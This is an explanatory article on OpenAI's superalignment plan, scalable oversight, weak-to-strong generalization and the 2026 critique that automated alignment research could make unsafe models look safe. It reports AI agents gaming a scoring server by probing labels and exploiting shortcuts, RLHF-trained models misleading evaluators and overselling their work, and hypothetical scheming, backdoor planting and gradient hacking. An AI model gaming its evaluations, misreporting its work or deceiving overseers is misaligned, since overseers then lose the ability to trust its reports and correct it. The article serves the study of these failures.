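# OpenAI's superalignment plan and the charge that automated alignment research breeds false assurance

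## OpenAI's plan to build an AI that does alignment research

Superalignment was a research programme at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend and to act on acceptable values. OpenAI proposed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, instead of working out directly how to align a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass any human in most domains. It would then run the automated researcher at enormous scale on the problem of aligning the researcher's successors. The company published the idea in August 2022 and gave it to a dedicated team in July 2023. It disbanded the team in May 2024, but the aim is still part of its 2026 research programme. Critics hold that automated alignment research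 could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, and so hasten its release.

### Where human feedback stops working

The plan grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a simpler method that had worked better than its inventors expected. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported that people preferred InstructGPT, which the company had trained this way, to an untuned model a hundred times its size. The tuning took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

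RLHF assumes that raters can tell good work from bad, which the three authors called its "fundamental limitation". Raters can usually judge a short chat reply, but they struggle to judge a large codebase or find a flaw in a scientific paper. Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, explained in an August 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that raters penalise the mistakes they notice. A model could therefore learn to avoid all mistakes or only those that raters notice, and the training data fit both lessons equally well.

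Later measurements support his claim. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF raised people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making the answers more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. Models optimised against a better reward misled people far less often, which points to the quality of the feedback as the cause.

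### Using AI to check AI

Leike, Schulman and Wu built their approach on three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. The second is part of scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. OpenAI favoured a version called recursive reward modelling. Developers first use RLHF to train an assistant on a task people can judge, such as pointing out bugs. A person with that assistant can then supervise a model on a harder task, such as writing the whole program, and that model can help people supervise a harder task still.

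Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested a simple form of this at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a language model to criticise summaries, then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's criticisms in view. Labellers listed about 50% more flaws with the criticisms. Because they might have accepted bad criticisms, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and record it. Labellers caught the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted ones.

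The effect was real but limited. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional flaws were minor, typically omissions from the summary. Summarising a passage is also something people can do themselves. Leike granted this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a December 2022 essay, and wondered whether the labellers had not been very careful.

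Saunders and colleagues also looked for flaws that a model could detect but did not report. They trained the model as a discriminator, which only labels an answer flawed or sound, and compared its performance with that of the written criticisms. A wide gap would mean that the model could detect flaws that its criticisms did not convey to human readers. They found no clear sign that the gap shrank as models grew. Leike was surprised that the gap was so small, but worried that it did not shrink.

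Recent evidence on AI assistance is less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-relevant questions. Committees of three unaided raters got 62.5% right and the AI alone got 65.3%, but they erred on different questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. AI assistance did not achieve that gain. Raters who saw three candidate answers from a model got 20.6% right on the questions the model had got wrong, compared with 36.7% for raters working alone. Splitting each question into subtasks slightly raised overall accuracy but did about as badly on the questions the model had got wrong.

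The comparison was observational, and the raters were online workers with no particular training in alignment. The assistants also gave answers, whereas the 2022 model had raised objections. That difference may matter a good deal, because readers go back to the work when they see an objection but are inclined to agree with a ready answer. Still, as of October 2026 there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

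### Why hand the research to an AI

Even with better checking, researchers would still need to work out how to align a superintelligence. In OpenAI's essay, the three authors wrote that nobody knows a solution that would keep working however capable AI becomes, and that finding one is probably very difficult. They proposed a more modest goal, which was to build and align a system that can make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, then let it take over more and more of the work. Human researchers would shift from producing research to reviewing it.

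OpenAI expected such a system to be easier to align than a superintelligence because it could be narrower, needing human-level ability only in the domains relevant to alignment research. Language models looked suitable because much alignment work consists of text and code, the models had absorbed a great deal about human values from the internet, and they did not pursue goals of their own by default. The point about goals has held up worst, since companies now run language models as agents. Researchers are applying controls to those agents that should work even if a model tries to subvert them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers this work.

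Leike also argued that too few people do alignment research and that a company cannot quickly hire more. Once AI does the work, the company can move computer chips from making models more capable to making them safer. He thought this would be easier to request than asking colleagues to stop what they were doing.

### The claim that evaluation is easier than production

The plan depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad with much less effort than it takes to do the research. Leike made the fullest case that they can in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Solutions to NP problems, a large class in computer science, are quick to verify but, as far as anyone can tell, often very slow to find. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers judge their staff's work in far less time than the staff spend doing it.

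His best example was peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on acceptance 77% of the time. But the conference rejects roughly three papers in four, so two committees rejecting papers at random at that rate would agree somewhat over 60% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since they can share a mistaken standard.

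Leike himself listed exceptions to the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. Writing your own signature is easier than recognising a forgery. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test what is in the bottle, and many poor products are sold. Two of his other exceptions are closer to the problem of checking alignment research done by an AI. If someone is afraid to run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Work designed to deceive is also harder to check than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who did not know about this method would miss it.

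Leike also argued that if people cannot recognise good alignment research, human research is in trouble too, because whoever solved the problem could not convince anyone else. This is a fair point about honest colleagues working at human speed, but it is weaker when the researcher is an AI trying to deceive its reviewers. Leike acknowledged the difficulty, telling 80,000 Hours that a reader might well miss the flaws in a paper written by an AI, and that fraudulent human research has sometimes gone undetected for decades.

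### The 2023 plan

The following summer, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort. Leike gave a rough schedule in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same month. After two years the team should know which techniques would align an automated researcher, after three it should have mostly built one, and it would spend the last year using it.

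To align the first automated researcher, OpenAI planned three steps.

1. **Training.** Scalable oversight would supply feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge. The team would also study generalisation, meaning whether a model that learns from supervision on easy tasks carries the intended behaviour over to tasks nobody can supervise, a question its later weak-to-strong experiments took up.
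2. **Validation.** Automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and automated interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, would look for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. **Stress testing.** Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught them.

Developers have to keep validation tests out of training. Suppose an interpretability tool can detect a model that is planning to deceive its overseers. If developers reward the model for passing that test, training may remove the deception or only the signs of it that the tool can detect, and a pass would not show which. Leike wanted the tests to provide independent evidence of whether a model was aligned or merely behaved well under observation. He also suggested training one model with scalable oversight and checking it with generalisation methods, doing the reverse with another,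 and comparing their answers. Keeping tests separate from training is hard in practice, because a developer who discards every failing model and retrains until one passes is also selecting for models that pass the test, though more slowly.

For stress testing, Leike wanted models that lied consistently in pursuit of something harmless, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase. The experimenters would learn how hard it is to produce a lying model that passes every check, without building one that could do damage.

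### Automation by task, and its arithmetic

Leike told AXRP that the AI would take over kinds of task from everyone on the team, such as implementing an experiment, reading the results and suggesting what to try next, rather than replace members one by one. Each task could be small and self-contained, so the system would need no long-term goals. This might waste some of its ability, but a system used in-house would not have to compete with rival products. He expected the wider industry to automate ordinary machine learning work anyway. His team's job was the rest, above all deciding which research was worth doing, and making the system trustworthy enough to be given such questions.

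Almost all of the gain would come from automating the last few percent of the work. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work, people still do 1 − *f* of it, and the same staff can finish 1/(1 − *f*) times as many projects. They could finish 10 times as many at 90% automation, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%, the range Leike gave. This assumes that the remaining work takes people no longer than it did before and that checking the AI's share takes no time. If reviewing a task takes a fraction *r* of the time needed to do it, output rises by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *rf*). Leike's figures for peer review, 12 hours to review 1,000 hours of work, give an *r* of 1.2%.

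| Time to review a task, as a share of the time to do it | 90% automated | 99% automated | 99.9% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
| 1.2% (Leike's peer review figures) | 9× | 46× | 77× |
| 10% | 5× | 9× | 10× |

Even if human review takes little time, it soon limits the pace of research, and further automation speeds things up very little. People could review only a random sample, as Leike expected they would, but they would then be relying on the AI to behave the same way in the work they don't review, which is again the generalisation problem.

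The plan was to align superintelligence in steps. The automated researcher would first align a model slightly more capable than itself, which would then align the next one. Leike reasoned that if people can align a system about as capable as they are, an aligned system of that ability should be able to align its successor. At each step, somebody must be confident enough in the new model to trust its research. Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier.

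### What the authors thought could go wrong

OpenAI's 2022 essay listed limitations of its approach. Using AI to help with evaluation could amplify subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant, and in a chain of models that each align the next, such an error could grow at each step. Lessons from current systems might not carry over if AI changes abruptly. The hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal. OpenAI also admitted that it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability, which became the validation step of its plan a year later.

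The most damaging item on the list was that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without being aligned first. If so, people would have to solve most of the problem before any model could help. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Leike on this, arguing that a good alignment researcher must be creative, able to plan and expert in how AI goes wrong, which comes close to describing a dangerous system. Leike answered that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical question. Developers can measure how well a model deceives people or copies itself out of the company's control, and compare that with how useful it is for research.

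OpenAI added in a footnote to the 2023 announcement that solving the problem includes giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Leike told Filan that his own team's confidence would not be enough and that outsiders would have to assess the result, because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. He most feared a case in which a model is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried, their tests are inconclusive, and each week of delay costs the company a billion dollars.

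## The charge that automated research would make unsafe models look safe

Leike's critics fear that automated research will produce evidence that looks conclusive but is wrong, whereas he most feared inconclusive evidence. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, make the fullest case for the critics' fear in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that a company could follow a plan like OpenAI's, with an AI researcher that sabotages nothing and with careful human reviewers, and still release a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was safe.

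In their version of the plan too, each model helps people align its successor. The work ends in an overall safety assessment of how likely the successor is to be safe, based on all the evidence. "Safe" here means not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. If it is favourable, the company deploys the successor and sets it to work on the next model, so the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the successor's own research.

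Automated alignment research can fail in three ways. The AI may already be scheming and sabotage the research. People and AI may fail to find a way to align the next model, but at least they will know they have failed. Or the research may contain errors that nobody notices, so the company believes it has succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues base their case only on unnoticed errors. This makes the charge harder to answer, because OpenAI designed much of its plan, including the stress tests, to catch a deceptive model, and an AI that isn't deceptive could pass all of those tests and still get the research wrong.

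### From proxies to a wrong verdict

Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is aligned, because that would mean giving it a chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it did. Researchers instead study proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and probes that read a network's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much the proxies reveal about the real model in real use.

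That decision is what Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, call a fuzzy task rather than a crisp one. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have answers that people can check clearly. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and experts may disagree about them. Fuzziness alone is not a great obstacle. People would struggle to define what makes something a picture of a bus, but they recognise one reliably and can train a model to do the same. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement of them is systematically flawed, because people then tend to err in the same direction and adding reviewers does not average the error away.

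The evidence that research is full of these tasks comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that they thought carried light, without good evidence for it. They abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. But the example also shows that experiment and theory can correct bad judgements that have lasted for decades. If alignment researchers could count on the same correction, their bad judgements would mostly just delay their work.

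So the argument depends most on its last premise, that people may act on a wrong verdict before anything corrects it. Someone trying to make models more capable can train one, score it on a benchmark and try again, but someone who wrongly judges a model safe may discover the mistake when the deployed model is already doing damage. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off in which tests that measure the outcome more directly are often less safe to run.

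A company that released its models gradually would learn something from small failures. Bowkis and colleagues grant that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because they tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. But a model that was scheming would have a reason to avoid small, revealing failures. The premise is therefore strongest for scheming, the subject of the assessment.

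Keeping the fuzzy work for people would not solve the problem, because human judgement is flawed and AI would still make fuzzy decisions within jobs that look crisp. An AI that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Later, AI would propose research directions, invent the metrics and draft the safety assessments. The people in charge would then oversee the research much as a funding body does, by reading reports from those doing the work.

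### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains unnoticed errors too, so the charge needs some reason to think that automation makes matters worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five.

The best-supported argument for the charge is optimisation pressure. Training an AI researcher on human approval would correct the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. Leike feared this of RLHF in general, and the 2024 experiments on misled evaluators suggest it too. Human scientists also write to please referees, but they aren't retrained on every verdict. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current models overselling their work and playing down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

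AI also makes mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not think to look for them. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming as `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Less obviously, the style of a test could reveal that it is a test, because models can recognise who wrote a text from slight clues. Mistakes like these may be easy to fix once somebody has noticed them. Reviewers should get better at spotting them with practice, at least until a new model makes different ones.

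AI can also produce a great deal of research, and more papers mean more errors in total, more hurried reviewers, and more hidden connections among the papers behind a safety assessment. A flawed metric could do the most damage, because if one AI invents a measure of alignment and others optimise against it, all of their results share the flaw.

The AI's outputs are also likely to be more alike than the work of different people, because copies of a model share their weights, their training data and any bias in the reward model used to train them. They may therefore all make the same mistake and then approve it, whereas human laboratories make different mistakes and criticise one another's.

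The fifth reason is that a method for aligning a superintelligence might rest on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns the AI has learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers could not find errors in such arguments. This matters mainly in the later stages of the plan, because OpenAI wanted its first automated researcher to be roughly as good as a human expert, and other experts can usually follow a human expert's arguments.

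These are reasons to expect a difference, but the four researchers do not measure how large it is. Readers could also respond to all five by trusting AI research less. If they discounted it heavily enough, the main result would be waste, because a company would pay for many papers and learn little from them. But to discount it by the right amount, readers would have to know roughly how unreliable the papers are and how correlated their errors are.

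### Ten papers resting on one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even when every paper in it is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how much the shared assumption could matter.

Suppose that, before any research, the chance that a model is scheming is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming, so together they divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That leaves odds of 1 to 4,096, a chance of about 0.02%.

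Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers carry no information, because a scheming model's results would look just as good as a safe model's. There are now two ways for a scheming model to end up with ten good papers. The assumption may be true and the results misleading anyway, which contributes 0.9 × 1/1,024, or the assumption may be false, which contributes 0.1. Together they make the ten results about 0.101 times as likely from a scheming model as from a safe one, so that

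chance of scheming = (0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%.

This is about a hundred times the figure for independent papers.

| Number of papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Automation makes papers easier to produce, but in this example extra papers soon stop being useful, because the risk stays above 2.4% however many the AI writes on the same assumption. Testing the assumption would reduce the risk far more. If researchers cut the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the original ten papers would leave a risk of about 0.3%.

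Correcting for a shared assumption takes simple arithmetic once somebody has identified it, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about the assumptions nobody has identified. Papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated, and the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. If a new model learned gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training, every paper whose conclusions depended on ruling this out would fail at the same time. A company could base its assessment on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the person or AI that chose them. Bayesian belief networks, which map how uncertain claims affect one another, may help, and specialists in safety cases have already proposed them for this purpose.

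The two training methods in OpenAI's plan face related difficulties. Scalable oversight usually splits a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AIs argue over a claim until a judge has to settle only one disputed step. This works when the steps form a deduction, but a safety assessment rests on probabilities that depend on one another, and existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine them. Some of the smaller questions also still lack clear answers, such as how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned one.

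The other method, generalisation, is to train an AI on a task with known answers in the hope that the skill carries over to a harder one. For instance, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better tests. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the AI learns to predict the results of bad tests. To confirm that the skill has carried over, researchers would also need either a way to judge the harder task or a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result. Bowkis and colleagues treat both as open research problems and do not call for companies to give up on automation.

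### Earlier objections, and how far the replies reach

Filan put a version of the charge to Leike in the 2023 AXRP interview. Developers want AI critics because people mistake work that sounds right for work that is right. Filan asked what would happen if training accidentally produced critics whose criticisms only sounded right. People would use those critics to train better ones and get steadily better at finding whatever sounded good to them.

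Leike agreed that this was a key problem for scalable oversight, and said that researchers could measure it. One measure is the discriminator-critique gap, the difference between the flaws a model detects as a discriminator and those its written criticisms mention. Saunders and colleagues had looked for this gap in summaries. Researchers can measure it by planting subtle flaws in answers. A small gap is reassuring, because if one copy of a model hid a flaw in some code, another copy would presumably report it.

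The measure assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model knows. Leike thought it would, since the training can adjust every weight in the network. In his simplified example, a single neuron registers whether the code is bad, and the number of examples needed to find it is about the logarithm of the number of neurons, or about 30 for a billion neurons. Filan replied that the discriminator might learn only what *seems* like a flaw. Leike suggested that AI could plant the flaws and people could verify the reason each one made the answer worse, which is easier than finding it. He conceded that this would still not be ground truth. He also proposed trying the oversight on deliberately deceptive models, as in his stress tests.

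These are good tests for sabotage, because they look for what a model knows and conceals. They are much weaker against the errors in the 2026 charge. The AI may not recognise those errors either, because it learned its judgement from people with the same blind spot. The discriminator and the critic would then both miss the error, and the gap between them would be zero. Flaws planted by AI do help with one of the five reasons. Leike expected them to resemble real AI mistakes, so they would show how often reviewers miss unfamiliar kinds of mistake.

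Irving had raised a different difficulty in 2024, in *Automation collapse*. If an AI invents new safety methods and people judge them only by the results of familiar tests, people can trust the outcome only if they have grounds for believing that the tests would expose any unsafe method the AI might produce. Those grounds amount to a safety case for the whole arrangement of AI, training environment and tests, and people would have to write it. The automated scheme then collapses into a human-written one in which AI fills in the details. People could avoid the collapse by checking the AI's methods and reasoning directly, but they had hoped to avoid that difficult work.

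The essay allows that a collapsed scheme might still make research much faster. It also recommends asking whether the same safety case would work with less automation, since weaker models are available sooner and are less likely to be misaligned. The argument supports the premise that somebody must judge how reliable the proxies are, however many experiments a method passes, but it does not show that this human work must grow with the research. One good safety case might cover thousands of AI-written methods, provided they stayed within the range it addressed.

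The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks people have "a real shot" at it, especially if they start with research that experiments or formal methods can check. Much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where researchers test hypotheses and humans have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can examine a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Humans have a much weaker record of judging what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, where people can do little except think and argue.

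Carlsmith would have AI do an enormous amount of experimental work first, including work on better ways to check conceptual research. For example, researchers might keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities could reach those results with the model's help. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to do biology or design products face many of the same evaluation problems.

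This is a strong reply to the premise that people judge research badly, because it starts automation where they judge it best. But it does not cover the overall safety assessment, which could be wrong even if all ten papers in the example were excellent experimental science. Carlsmith grants that a safety case is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine varied evidence into an estimate of risk, though he is cautiously optimistic that the first automated researcher will not require major conceptual advances. He also accepts the premise about late correction. Researchers can repeat a failed training run, but they may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

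Leike, by then at the AI company Anthropic, returned to the subject in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He accepted that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and that his team had made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He did not think this had to block the plan. He argued that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for instance by having one AI audit another for misaligned behaviour, and could write and refine scoring rubrics for others. An AI with poor research taste could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times. Human researchers could also read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, because alignment is their own field.

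The last point addresses the worry about arguments that people cannot follow, as long as the AI stays near human level. Replication is a weaker answer. It weeds out flukes, but copies of one model may all repeat the same mistake. A better score may not mean better alignment either, and Leike himself called automated auditing, his best current metric, "very imperfect". He observed that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their research time on decisions of taste. That matters for how much work AI can take over, but one quick misjudgement about what the evidence means could still spoil a safety assessment.

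The two sides have been in contact throughout. Bowkis and colleagues thank Leike for reviewing and discussing their paper, though this does not mean he endorsed it. Both sides regard hard fuzzy tasks as unsolved, but they disagree about how much research AI can safely take over in the meantime. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an Anthropic study, covers only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

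## What experiments show about weak supervision and automated researchers

OpenAI's plan can succeed only if methods that work on problems people can score also work on problems they can't. Nobody can test this directly, because the test would require scoring those same problems. Researchers have instead built substitute problems, where they know the right answers but withhold them from the model.

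In December 2023, the Superalignment team published an influential experiment on weak supervision, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). People supervising a superintelligence would be less capable than the system they supervised, so the team substituted a small language model for the people and used it to train a large one.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

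Each experiment took three training runs.

1. The team trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This weak supervisor then labelled a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score was the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model could do.

The team summarised the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

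PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal from its original training text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which of the student's abilities to use. Burns and colleagues called a student's improvement over its teacher weak-to-strong generalization.

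Students did better than their teachers in almost every setting, but the size of the gain varied a lot. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. Reward modelling, which RLHF depends on, gave a worse result for OpenAI's plan, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from a label, even a wrong one. On the language tasks, the team improved results by adding a confidence loss, a simple term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when that answer differs from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term sometimes hurt performance when the two models were close in size.

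The team also tried a small version of OpenAI's chain of successors, in which each model taught a slightly larger one. This worked better on chess puzzles than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. In preliminary experiments, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

### What the stand-in leaves out

Burns and colleagues named two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. One is that a superhuman model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may learn to reproduce human judgement, mistakes included, instead of using its own better judgement. GPT-4 had no such practice at imitating small models, and larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did.

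To see how much this mattered, the team added the supervisor's answer to every question so that the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since no real student would be given the supervisor's answer every time, but it shows that the main result depended on the supervisor being hard to imitate.

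The pattern of the teacher's mistakes also mattered. In a simplified experiment, the team compared two equally accurate sets of labels. Students did much better than their labels when the mistakes were random, but barely better when they could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly. The critics expect human mistakes about alignment to be systematic, which is the harder case.

The other reason for caution is that GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, but could not contain examples of superhuman alignment research. The team partly addressed this by teaching image models that had trained without any labels to classify pictures using labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. These models still recovered about half the gap, so a model can draw on knowledge that nobody has demonstrated to it, as long as it already has that knowledge.

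Later work also suggests that the results of weak supervision depend on what a model learned beforehand. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives the need for pre-training mathematically, in a simplified model of how networks learn. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with scarce data or unreliable rewards and finds that success depends largely on the model's state before that training. Models that quickly reached their maximum reward gave correct answers with reasoning that didn't support them, which a reviewer who checked only the answers would have missed.

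Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how far a student can move from its teacher's level. If *d* measures how much the two models disagree and *C* is a constant, then

teacher's error − *C*√*d* ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + *C*√*d*.

Training the student on the teacher's labels makes *d* smaller, so the more thoroughly the student learns them, the less it can improve on them. The confidence loss leaves more room for disagreement, but the same limit applies to how much worse the student can get. Somebody needs correct answers to find out whether a student that disagrees with its teacher is better or worse.

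Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to compute every score and to show how much performance depends on when training stops. Students often improved at first and then began to learn their teachers' mistakes. On language tasks, using the correct answers to choose the best stopping point raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. The team noted that this was cheating and did not count it as a method. Nobody will have correct answers for checking whether a superintelligence is scheming, so the paper supports the hope that a student can outperform its teacher but offers no way to confirm that it has.

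The team wrote that high-stakes use would require a thorough understanding of when and why the methods work, not just strong benchmark scores. They also warned that many seemingly different alignment plans rest on heavily correlated assumptions, a point that became central to the critics' case in 2026.

### Claude agents take on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment in full. Its coauthors include Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a way to use a model with half a billion parameters to train one with 4 billion to judge chat replies. Each agent had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned the PGR of anything it submitted.

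Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly searching for methods that suited the test. The researchers' trials of the methods on new tasks are more informative. They tuned the best method's settings for two new kinds of task but changed nothing else. It scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse.

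They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the method tested was a different one, which had scored 0.78. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspected they had not drawn out Sonnet 4's own judgements properly, because they had tried only one simple way of asking for them. They also acknowledged that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

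The agents also tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents changed one answer at a time and checked whether the PGR rose to work out the correct label. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after they patched the environment.

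Some of the shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on test questions that the researchers deliberately made different from the training questions. This is close to what the critics fear, because a bad method passed a test that should have exposed it. However, the researchers found the tricks and disqualified those entries. They also reported that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. That supports Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than production, at least when people can still follow the methods and the task has an answer key.

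The study also bears on the critics' claim that copies of one model will work too much alike. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Even vague suggestions, such as trying interpretability tools, were enough to make their ideas more varied. Similar ideas make a shared mistake more likely, though not certain.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

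Anthropic's August 2026 study used a task closer to ordinary alignment work. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring.

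The score for each benchmark was how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A monitor read the code before each run and blocked any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

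According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then tested one leading method for each behaviour on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. They also used Petri, a tool that tries to provoke misbehaviour in simulated conversations, and saw improvements in almost every case.

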